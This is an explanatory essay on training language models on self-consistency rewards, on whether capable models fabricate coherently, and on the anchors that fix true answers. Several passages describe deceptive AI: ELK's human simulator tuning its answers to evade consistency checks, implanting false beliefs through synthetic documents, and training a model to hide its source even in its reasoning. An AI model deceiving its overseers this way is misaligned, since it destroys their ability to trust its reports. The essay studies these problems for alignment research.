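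The comparison leaves out 92 of the 256 questions, on which the responses were all right or all wrong. Training with correct answers makes no adjustment on these questions, because every response gets the same reward. But when all the responses are wrong, training on the majority vote can still strengthen the most common mistake, and these are the questions most like the ones that nobody can answer. Training with correct answers also ended with better majority answers on new questions.

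Still, among new questions on which the model's majority answer had been wrong, it became right about three times as often as chance would explain. The theorems about single questions do not account for this effect across questions.

Rahman and colleagues found something similar when they replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. On maths and science, Qwen models kept improving on tests even with 70% of the answers replaced. Llama on maths and science, and Qwen on puzzles about graphs, did clearly worse once half the answers were wrong. The damage can be substantial even for models that tolerate some wrong answers. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, replacing all the answers this way lowered scores by an average of 9.8 percentage points on five maths tests.

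### Answers that vary and are still false

A model that answers 0 to everything is easy to catch, but one that gives each question its own plausible but wrong answer, and repeats it every time, would be much harder to catch. There is some evidence that this happens, though less than for collapse.

In the most direct test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which Qwen3-1.7B-Base's majority answer was nearly always wrong and more than 40% of its responses agreed on it. They then trained the model on those problems with majority voting. After 100 updates, none of the majority answers was right, and the responses were converging on them. Yet the model became more accurate on two sets of competition problems, so it cannot have been giving the same answer to every problem. It seems to have settled on separate false answers to the 32 problems. The test used one small model and a few problems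 chosen for the purpose, so it shows that the failure can happen, but not how often.

Training on test questions suggests roughly how often a model rewarded only for agreeing with itself might settle on false answers. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US maths competition, without giving it the answers. By the end of training, the model gave a single answer to nearly every problem, and its accuracy had not collapsed. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zuo and colleagues used a similar method to raise the same model's accuracy on these problems from 12.9% to 40.2%. If a model gives one stable answer to nearly every problem and only about 40% are right, more than half of its answers are stable and false. This figure is approximate because it combines results from different experiments. The same reasoning applies to any model that agrees with itself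 almost completely but is far from perfectly accurate.

Average accuracy can hide a drop in the number of different problems a model solves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models, after majority-vote training, no longer solved 21.6% of the problems and newly solved only 0.7%, while the accuracy of single responses stayed flat or rose. This can happen if a model becomes more reliable on problems it usually solved and stops solving those it solved only occasionally.

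The convergence theorem also predicts that training removes responses that don't end in the majority answer, but keeps the original mix of reasoning among those that do. A wrong majority answer would therefore come with the same arguments the model gave for it before training, rather than the random words that Shafayat and colleagues saw after collapse. These experiments graded only final answers, so they don't show how convincing people would find the reasoning.

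The most effective way to prevent collapse without using correct answers could make this problem harder to see. Shafayat and colleagues recorded the starting model's majority answers and used them as fixed targets throughout training. A model that answers 1 to everything then earns no reward on most questions. Training was much more stable, and the model did about as well as with repeated voting.

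Ni, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning*, also used fixed targets to train a model that solves visual tasks by generating videos. They were concerned that it would otherwise learn to mark nothing when asked to highlight an object. With this training, the share of mazes it solved rose from 59.1% to 95.6%. Voting worked very well on some of the tasks because the model's mistakes were scattered. In an object-finding task, a single video from the untrained model was right 48.4% of the time, while locations that at least nine of ten videos agreed on were right 98.7% of the time.

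But fixed targets keep every mistake in the first vote. If 12 gets more votes than 15 at the start, 12 remains the target, however much the model later learns from other questions. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of the MATH-500 problems and 73% of the AIME 2024 problems.

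## Does a more capable model fabricate more coherently?

A more capable model probably does fabricate more coherently when only its own answers could contradict it, because it can keep a longer false story consistent. If outside observations settle the question, capability doesn't help, since no false answer fits them. Experiments support parts of this. Larger models make fewer scattered mistakes than smaller ones but about as many mistakes that they repeat every time, and training can make a model reason fairly consistently from a false fact. The experiments below do not measure whether larger models lie more consistently when they know the truth.

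### Why a lie might be expensive

A liar has to work to keep his answers consistent, while honest answers are consistent because the events they describe actually happened. *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a man who falsely says he was on a business trip. When someone asks what the trip was about, he invents confidential negotiations with a major client. The listener then offers to call and thank his boss, so the man has to say that the boss is out.

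Yudkowsky accepts that liars often get away with it. His point is that people "often fail to imagine all the facts they would need to distort". Someone who tells a geologist that a pebble came from a certain beach doesn't know which features of the pebble could give the lie away. (In a companion post, *Dark Side Epistemology*, he adds that according to a geologist, this lie would work for a pebble from a driveway, because most of those do come from beaches.)

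This difficulty comes from the liar's ignorance, so it should shrink as the liar learns more. If a model has as much knowledge of geology as the geologist, it can name a beach where such pebbles occur.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases a training proposal on a similar idea. Two AI agents argue about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave more true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one version, only the debaters can see a photo of a cat. The honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar claims that the photo shows a dog and that the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. The argument narrows to a single pixel, which the honest debater can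 reveal to the judge. People who played this informally found it extremely difficult to lie.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. Two programs saw the digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels that the programs took turns revealing. The honest program won 74.4% of the time when the lying program could switch to any wrong digit during the game, and 88.9% of the time when the lying program had to name a digit at the start and stick to it. Having to commit to one digit therefore made lying harder, at least in a game where neither side could fake a pixel.

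Two other results suggest the same. Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-5's deliberately wrong maths solutions supported one another less than its honest ones did. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs, though a persuasive argument is not necessarily consistent.

Irving and colleagues' example of counting prime numbers shows how far a lie has to spread. Suppose a debater claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The opponent asks for the counts in each half, which must add up to 26, so at least one of them is also wrong. The debater correctly gives 15 for the numbers up to 50, but gives 11 for the rest, which should be 10. The opponent keeps halving the range that contains the error until the debater has to claim that a single number, such as 57, is prime. The judge can check that 57 is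 3 × 19.

This lie takes only seven false statements. Even if the debater had to give all 199 counts, one for every range that the halving could produce, only those seven would be false and all the sums would still be correct. The check on 57 exposes the lie, which checking the sums alone would never do.

### Why a lie might be cheap

A model that can work out the truth can apply the same reasoning to a changed set of facts. A weather program takes no longer to make a forecast from a false starting temperature than from the true one, and the false forecast obeys the same physics. A model that answers questions from its picture of the world can replace that picture with an altered one and answer from that in the same way. Its answers agree because they all come from the same altered picture, so it doesn't need to remember its earlier lies or adjust them one by one.

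Some readers of Yudkowsky's post made related objections. One pointed out that an AI could lie about whether its goals had changed, and nobody could catch the lie until the AI acted on those goals. Another described a hobby of inventing accounts of reality that are plainly false but share enough of its structure to be consistent.

In Yudkowsky's story, the man who invents a business trip is in trouble because he can't control what his boss will say. Under constraint-only supervision, the model answers every question, including the ones the boss would answer.

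### Testing both arguments

The argument that lying takes little extra work clearly holds when the constraints have a symmetry. For example, the forecaster who reverses every forecast for unrelated events can answer any question by swapping "happens" and "does not happen" in it and giving an honest forecast for the new question. If asked whether A and B will both happen, the forecaster gives the true probability that neither will. The extra work is one rewording per question, no matter how many questions came before.

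Observations can force a model that tells one lie to tell others. Suppose a company has three accounts holding $60 million, $40 million and $40 million. An auditor can't see the balances, but knows from the bank that the first two add up to $100 million and the last two to $80 million. If a model reports only $30 million for the first account, it has to report $70 million for the second and $10 million for the third to match those totals. The first lie requires two more, as Yudkowsky would expect, but the model can work out each of them with a single subtraction.

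With a hundred accounts and the 99 totals of neighbouring pairs, the lie would require changing every balance. A person would probably make a mistake, but a program only has to subtract $30 million from every odd-numbered account and add $30 million to every even-numbered one. This works as long as no balance falls below zero.

Suppose the auditor of the three accounts also learns that the first and third add up to $100 million. Only the true balances fit all three totals, so even the most capable liar can't find another set. Capability matters when some false answers fit the observations but a careless lie would contradict them, because a strong liar then passes where a weak one gets caught.

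Irving and colleagues accept this limit. They note that debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. They also warn against rewarding both agents for seeming honest, because the two could collude on statements that "sound consistent but are both lies".

An honest debater can keep its advantage over a much stronger liar when some facts can be checked. The original theory of debate assumed that the honest side could run exponentially long simulations, which no real system could do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that the honest side can win with a number of steps that grows only polynomially with problem size, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. Whether this carries over to real systems is unsettled. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*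 (2025) rests its argument on four claims, one of which is that good debaters are mostly honest, and identifies open research problems.

### Saying what people would believe

In the diamond vault example, *Eliciting latent knowledge* calls the honest reporter a "direct translator" and the one that says what a person watching the video would believe a "human simulator". The two give the same answers whenever people would be right, so training on questions that people can answer doesn't distinguish between them.

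The human simulator, for example, answers from an altered picture of the world, namely the world as people believe it to be. Its answers always match the video and are about as consistent as people's beliefs.

In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu looked for a consistency check that would expose the human simulator. In their example, the AI sometimes uses a pattern of memory access that people can see but don't understand. When it does, there is a 49% chance that someone tampers with the camera and, independently, a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People think that tampering and a successful defence are equally unlikely, so whenever the diamond looks safe, the human simulator gives each explanation a probability of about 50%.

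Over all cases, the human simulator therefore gives tampering and a successful defence a probability of 25% each. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time, but in the human simulator's answers they almost never do, since either one is enough to explain the picture. The direct translator gives tampering 49% and a successful defence 1%, with no such link between them. Each of the human simulator's answers looks reasonable, but the pattern across many cases is suspicious, and training could penalize it.

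The counterexample is a reporter that starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for correlations that a checker would detect, and adjusts its answers to cancel them. Choosing the direction of each adjustment requires information about where people's beliefs are wrong. A model twice as large as the human one might contain enough of that information, even if the AI's full model were a trillion times as large as the human one.

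By this argument, greater capability could favour the dishonest reporter. As the AI's model of the world grows, honest translation can take more and more work, because the gap between the AI's concepts and ours widens. The work needed to look consistent depends mainly on what people know and can check, which stays the same.

A penalty on computation has the same weakness. It can favour the direct translator, which looks up what the AI has already worked out, over the human simulator, which has to reason through a person's whole picture of the world. But if that reasoning is easy enough, translation takes more computation than simulation once the AI is large enough. Christiano, Cotra and Xu are much more hopeful about this penalty than about their earlier proposals, because harder training questions might make simulating people take too much computation. Their counterexamples show how training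 could fail in the worst case and do not estimate how often it would.

More observations help only if at least one of them reveals what happened. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, a person adds extra sensors to the vault. The AI may notice them, or guess where they are from the person's past actions. Predicting all their readings may then be little harder than predicting one, and the reporter can say whatever a person would conclude from the full set. If none of the sensors exposes the theft, that answer is false even though it fits every reading.

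Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the human simulator says "the diamond is safe" both when it is safe and when a thief has tampered with the camera. The Alignment Research Center replies that a reporter could use the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a possible world that fits the observations, then answer as if that world were real.

### Mistakes that larger models repeat

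The evidence on accidental errors is more direct. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on trivia and science questions. Whenever a model's main answer was wrong, the researchers sampled 15 more answers to the same question. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise.

They compared nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The share of errors that are self-consistent therefore goes up with size. For example, if a small model makes 400 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones, and a large model makes 100 of each, the share rises from 20% to 50%. (These numbers are invented.)

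This doesn't necessarily mean the same mistakes survive as models grow. A larger model may correct some of a smaller model's repeated errors but settle on a wrong answer to questions where the smaller model wavered, leaving the totals the same. Tan and colleagues don't know what causes the repeated errors, but suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

Self-consistent errors are hard to detect. One standard method measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it had an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones, slightly worse than chance. That failure follows almost by definition, since the researchers selected these errors for not varying. It is more worrying that a probe trained on the model's activations, with correct labels, fell from 0.92 on inconsistent errors to 0.79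 on self-consistent ones. Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised the 0.79 to 0.87.

The second model helps because different models often repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. But that may not remain true. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models that were individually accurate, and between models from the same developer or with the same architecture.

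The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The 9.6% is low partly because the larger Llama model answers many of the questions correctly, while Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong. A multiple-choice question also has far fewer possible wrong answers.

More accurate models may agree more often when both are wrong simply because they can rule out more of the wrong options, as Kim and colleagues partly acknowledge. Suppose a question has one right option and three wrong ones. Two weak models that choose among the wrong options at random agree a third of the time when both are wrong. If two stronger models both rule out the same two wrong options, they always agree when both are wrong, because only one wrong option is left. This agreement is still a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another. The measure that Kim and colleagues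 use, like an earlier one by Goel and colleagues, is designed to avoid counting models as similar merely because both are often right. Goel and colleagues' measure also takes into account agreement on correct answers and the probabilities that the models assign.

Both studies concern honest mistakes. They also test a very weak kind of coherence, which is whether a model repeats its own answer to a single question or matches another model's answer. They do not show whether a model's wrong answers to different questions fit together.

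### Reasoning from an implanted falsehood

Researchers can test whether a model can build a wider set of coherent false answers by training it to believe something false. In synthetic document finetuning, one language model writes thousands of news stories, textbook passages and papers that treat a false claim as true, and researchers train another model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used this method to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

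They then gave the model tasks that the false fact would affect only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model usually answered as if the fact were true, except for some of the most implausible facts. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

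Most of the beliefs also persisted after Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions. When Slocum and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B and made it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, its belief in the false facts hardly changed.

The exceptions support the view that lies are hard to keep consistent. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. A law of gravity affects so much of what a model knows that a contradiction is hard to avoid, while a cake recipe affects very little.

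The researchers also helped make the falsehoods coherent. For each one, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true, including background and supporting reasons. They did this partly because a falsehood such as a changed law of gravity raises further questions, like whether a year would still be the same length. The model's answers to the indirect questions went beyond these descriptions, but it didn't have to invent the whole story.

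Slocum and colleagues report that implanted beliefs are at least as deep in larger models as in smaller ones. This is the closest their work comes to testing the effect of capability, and it suggests that knowing more about the world doesn't protect a model from this kind of training.

The model fabricates by accident here, because the training changes what it treats as true. A probe trained to recognize ordinary true statements usually classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the original facts as false. A stricter probe, trained to find implanted falsehoods in a smaller model, caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones.

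Slocum and colleagues also tried telling the model the false fact in a persuasive prompt. The prompted model used the fact in practical tasks about as readily as the trained model did, but it was much less robust and often abandoned the fact when challenged. A prompted model is closer to pretending than a trained one, but nobody had trained this one to keep up the pretence, so the result doesn't show how well a model could do with practice.

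### A model that accepts any fact it is given

A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), provides some of that practice. Sutradhar and Roger wanted to study how models behave when they believe something false, without a new training run for each fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of facts, and put the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. They then gave it false facts that had not appeared in training.

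A response counted as a success if it followed the false fact without mentioning the prompt. The success rate on simple questions was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Part of this rise comes from the trained models no longer mentioning the prompt, which the original model almost always did when it went along with a false fact.

This is close to what the argument that lying takes little effort predicts. After one round of training, a single sentence in the prompt is enough to change the model's answers on related tasks, and its scores on three general tests hardly change. The model also invents details that aren't in the prompt. In one response, it cited made-up authorities for the false claim and dismissed the true one as outdated.

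The false story was still weaker than one implanted by training on that fact alone. The model abandoned it more often when a user doubted its answer and said that authoritative sources disagreed. It was also worse at maintaining the story on questions that assumed the true fact. Sutradhar and Roger graded each conversation on whether it followed the false fact, so they did not test whether hundreds of separate answers would satisfy a set of constraints together.

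They also checked whether the model was secretly treating the fact as false. Their tool translates a model's activations into words, and they measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact, but not when the trained model did. So the trained model seems to have believed the fact for as long as it was in the prompt, and was probably not lying in the ordinary sense.

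In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on the false fact and never naming the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to training a model to fabricate on purpose. The training made the model mention the prompt less often and hold its position better when users pushed back, but it slightly reduced the model's success on questions that assumed the true fact. Sutradhar and Roger warn that it also made their main test less trustworthy, because they had trained the model on the behaviour the test measures.

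## What must be added to constraints to fix the true answer?

Constraints need an anchor, meaning known facts that rule out every false answer the constraints allow. One number is sometimes enough to determine a whole function, while forecasts of unrelated events need the outcome of each event. Checking a proof needs no anchor, though someone still has to confirm that it proves the right statement.

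### Boundary conditions

When the temperature u along an insulated metal rod has stopped changing over time, it satisfies the equation u″ = 0, so it changes at a constant rate along the rod. Every straight line u = a + bx satisfies this equation. Checking the equation at more points would not narrow the choice, but measuring the temperature at two points would. If a one-metre rod is at 20°C at one end and 100°C at the other, the temperature x metres from the cooler end must be 20 + 80x °C.

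Mathematicians call such facts boundary conditions, or initial conditions if they describe the start of a process. A physics-informed neural network learns to solve a differential equation by minimizing a loss that adds up how badly its output breaks the equation at a set of chosen points and how far it misses the known conditions. *Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation* (2026) describes a heat-conduction problem in which such a network satisfied the equation almost perfectly but got the temperatures badly wrong.

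In *On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems*, Rohrhofer, Posch and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict fluid flowing past a round obstacle fast enough to shed vortices in a regular rhythm. They gave it the true flow for the first 3 of 18 time units, and the equations of fluid motion for all 18. After the data ended, the network's flow settled into a steady stream without vortices. Its error on the equations was 8.28 × 10⁻⁵, lower than the 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ of a network trained on the true flow throughout, so anyone comparing the two on the equations alone would have chosen the wrong one.

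Steady flow solves those equations, but it is unstable and does not follow from the starting data. The network could reach it because training only minimizes the total error. Its output can violate the equations briefly as it leaves the true flow, then satisfy them almost exactly for the rest of the period.

Rohrhofer and colleagues found the same problem with a pendulum, which obeys its equation at every moment if it hangs still or balances upright. In one set of runs, they trained 100 networks on a pendulum released at 175°, almost upright. Over 2.5 seconds, 99 learned the true motion, compared with 92 over 5 seconds and only one over 7.5 seconds. The initial condition was the same each time, so an anchor can fail to determine what a network learns far from it, even when it fixes the answer in theory.

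Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, blame a different weakness. Their networks satisfied the equation at the points where training checked it but violated it in between. With 144 points, a network failed to learn a simple wave, but it succeeded with the same points once they also penalized sharp changes in the equation error around each point. This remedy needs no new information about the answer, because the original network was outside the feasible set.

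But checking more points does not remove every wrong solution. For an equation that describes how alloys separate, Rohrhofer and colleagues prove that a function equal to 0 in the middle and −1 on both sides scores perfectly at randomly chosen points. The function violates the equation only where it jumps, and random points almost never land there. A network that received new points at every training step was still close to this function after 50,000 steps, and a second network reached the right solution only in a run of 200,000 steps.

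This kind of anchor requires a measurement. Reading two thermometers is easy, but anchoring a flow requires measuring its whole starting state, and nobody can go back and measure that state if it wasn't recorded at the time.

### One value that selects a function

Suppose a program takes a digit from 0 to 9 and returns a digit, and the correct function satisfies f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), where we keep only the last digit of every result. Without this rule, there are ten billion possible functions. With it, f(2) must be f(1) + f(1), f(3) must be f(2) + f(1), and so on, so f(x) is always x times f(1). That leaves ten functions, one for each value of f(1). If we also know that f(1) is 3, the function must be 3x.

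Other values can be less useful:

- f(0) is 0 in all ten functions, so it rules out none of them.
- f(5) is either 0 or 5, and each value leaves five functions.
- f(2) leaves two. If it is 6, the function could be 3x or 8x.

If someone mistakenly reports that f(1) is 4, this wrong anchor and the rule together give a wrong answer for every input except 0.

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld used this relation to test programs in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (1993). They showed that if a program passes the check on nearly all random pairs, it must agree with one of the permitted functions on nearly all inputs, so a tester doesn't have to try every pair.

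The relation can also repair scattered mistakes. To find f(x), we pick a random r and calculate f(x + r) − f(r). If a program that works with much larger numbers is wrong on 1% of its inputs, this calculation is wrong at most 2% of the time, and a majority vote over several values of r makes errors even rarer. But the repair can only move the program to the nearest function that satisfies the relation. A program that mostly computes 8x becomes one that always computes 8x, even if the right function was 3x.

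### What a proof checker settles

A formal proof is valid if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Validity depends only on how the steps relate to each other, which a program can check. If two different proofs pass, both are valid, so it doesn't matter that the constraints allow more than one proof.

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that independently written checkers accepted the proof. People could therefore know that the proof was valid without following its argument.

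People did have to check which statement the proof establishes. As the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out, anyone can write a complicated formula and name it after the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore treats the statement separately from the proof. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. The experts' reading of that statement connects the proof to the actual hypothesis, and it is far less work than reading the proof's 17 million lines.

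It is easy to get a formal statement wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

No proof of that statement could pass, but a statement that differs from the intended one can be true. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them, the code doesn't include the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries.

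The more definitions a statement depends on, the more work it takes to check. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones, and it treats the proof itself as the best evidence that the statement is right. This is a fairly strong argument from coherence, because an error in the definitions would often make such a theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. The proof would not reveal an error that left the theorem true.

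A checked formal proof also doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a correct proof with the right factors. The theorem is true, but a reader who assumed that the Lean check covered the written argument would have wrongly accepted that argument.

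Proof checking can serve as a training reward too. In Gupta and Joshi's method, a model's majority answer to a maths problem is rewarded only if a program can prove it in Lean. In one comparison, the trained model averaged 35.40 over nine tests, against 35.56 for one trained on correct answers. The program first has to translate the problem and answer into Lean, and about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. The method only works for questions that can be stated formally, which excludes most forecasts and most questions about the physical world.

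### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Under the right assumptions, agreement between several programs reveals how accurate each one is, without any labels. Suppose three programs answer the same yes-or-no questions and make independent errors, so that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. If program i is right with probability pᵢ, let cᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Two programs agree when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra shows that their rate of agreement aᵢⱼ satisfies

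2aᵢⱼ − 1 = cᵢ × cⱼ.

Three programs give three such equations, which we can solve for the three unknowns. For example,

c₁² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

Suppose programs 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. If c₁ is 0.8, the programs are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. But c₁ could also be −0.8, which would make them right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Reversing every answer leaves the agreement unchanged, as it did for the mirror-image forecaster, so we need one more fact to choose between the two solutions, for example that at least one program does better than guessing.

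Emmanouil Platanios, Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell showed how to do this in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014). They also handled somewhat dependent errors by making weaker assumptions, and their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on two real datasets. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016), Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang estimated a single model's error on unfamiliar data. Their method requires inputs that split into three parts, which must be independent of one another given the true answer.

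The estimate can be far too high when the programs tend to make the same errors. Suppose all three programs get the same 20% of questions wrong, and each is independently right 90% of the time on the rest. Each is then right on 72% of all questions. Any two programs agree on all of the shared errors and on 82% of the other questions, so they agree on 85.6% overall. From that agreement rate, the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 92%.

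A fourth program would let us test the assumption, because c₁c₂ × c₃c₄ should equal c₁c₃ × c₂c₄. But if the fourth program is also caught by the trap and is otherwise like the rest, every pair agrees equally often, so the test still passes.

Language models often fall into the same traps. According to a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine frontier models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Smarter ways of combining their verdicts recovered at most 11% of what the panel lost by not being independent. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence unless their errors are independent, which would require models with different data and training, or sources that don't involve a model at all.

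### Choosing which problems to label

If a model can satisfy the constraints and still be wrong, the most direct remedy is to add some correct answers. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested how much a small number of correct answers would help in training with a majority-vote reward. They used DAPO, the set of maths problems on which several earlier models had collapsed, and provided correct answers for 20% of the problems.

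To decide which problems to label with a correct answer, the method compares the update that a majority vote would cause with the update that the correct answer would cause. Suppose five of eight responses to a problem share a wrong answer and the other three are right. The vote then rewards the five wrong responses and penalizes the three right ones, so a label is as valuable as it can be. If all eight responses are wrong, a label can cancel the reward for the common mistake, but there is no right response to reward instead. The method therefore tends to use labels on problems that the model sometimes solves.

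Calculating this gap requires knowing the correct answer. Wang and colleagues' practical method, CARE, therefore trains two small classifiers to predict the gap from the model's activations, the lengths of its responses and how its votes split. CARE keeps the majority vote on the problems where it looks most reliable, obtains labels where they look most valuable and discards the other problems. The table gives average scores on six maths tests for three sizes of Qwen3 model, measured in billions of parameters.

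| Training signal | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Votes, with labels for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Votes, with labels for the 20% with the largest true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE, with labels for 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Labels for everything | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Random labels were almost useless. The researchers' stated goal is the best score at any point in training, so the table understates the difference in stability. Most runs collapsed later, but CARE's did not.

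Gupta and Joshi accurately summarize this result: labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when targeted but not when random. Their summary omits how many problems CARE discarded. For the two larger models, CARE labelled 20% of the problems, kept the vote on 25% and discarded the other 55%. Discarding matters a lot, since the runs with random labels also improved when Wang and colleagues removed the unlabelled problems. On the smallest model, perfectly targeted labels did no better than random ones when the votes on the other problems were kept.

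The choice of which problems to label still matters. CARE did worse when it chose labels at random among the problems with unreliable votes. On a set of logic puzzles, the smallest model scored 6.4 with labels for randomly chosen problems, 14.7 with perfectly targeted labels, and 21.0 with CARE, about the same as with labels for every problem.

CARE needs about 3,480 correct answers for each pass through the data, and training took 8% longer than with random labels. Wang and colleagues tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters. The larger obstacle is that someone must be able to answer the problems CARE selects. Labels on easier questions might substitute for these answers, but they worked unevenly in Canavan and colleagues' tests.

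### Using another model as the source of reward

When people can't supply answers, another model might be able to. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) trained small models to write responses to which a separate, frozen model assigns high probability. The reward for each word or part of a word is the logarithm of the probability the frozen model gives it. The trained model can't earn this reward just by being self-consistent.

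Six models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters were trained, with a version of Google's Gemma as the second model. Two language models then compared each model's responses to 805 prompts before and after training. They chose the trained model's response 52.5% to 71.4% of the time, counting ties as half.

A control experiment shows how much of this came from the second model's knowledge. Judges preferred the trained model 70% of the time with the best second model, 63% when the generator scored its own responses, and 55.8% when the second model had random weights and so contained no knowledge. An outside model therefore did help, but less than the headline results suggest.

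This anchor ties the answers to those to which the second model assigns high probability, and a probable answer may be false. In one example that Gorbett and Shirazi present as a success, the question is whether Facebook's parent company changed its name. The trained model begins with "No" and then gives the new name, Meta Platforms. The judges were also language models, so the win rates measure which answers such models choose.

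The method requires memory and computation for a second model, and Gorbett and Shirazi did not test whether long training makes the first model behave more like the second. It also works best when the second model is more capable than the one in training. No such model exists for training the most capable model, and the evidence that accurate models increasingly make the same mistakes suggests that an equally capable model would be a poor substitute.

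### Waiting for the outcome

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Chandak et al. and Yuan et al. found that training on resolved questions can improve accuracy and consistency together.

A few outcomes are enough to expose a large error. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten unrelated events a probability of 0.8, and its mirror image gives each of them 0.2. Each event that happens multiplies the odds that the original is the better forecaster by four, and each event that doesn't happen divides them by four. If eight of the ten happen, the odds favour the original by 4⁶, or about 4,000 to 1.

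Small errors take much longer to find. If the right probability is 0.6 and a rival forecaster always says 0.55, it takes about 590 outcomes, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the rival. Collecting that many is practical for next week's events, since thousands of questions resolve every month, but not for rare ones.

Outcomes also check a forecaster only on the questions they resolve and on any others it treats in the same way. If a forecaster reverses all its probabilities, a few outcomes are enough to reveal the error everywhere. If it is right about elections but reverses its probabilities for wars, the error stays hidden until someone scores the questions about wars. Training on outcomes therefore relies on the hope that a skill learned on resolved questions carries over to the rest.

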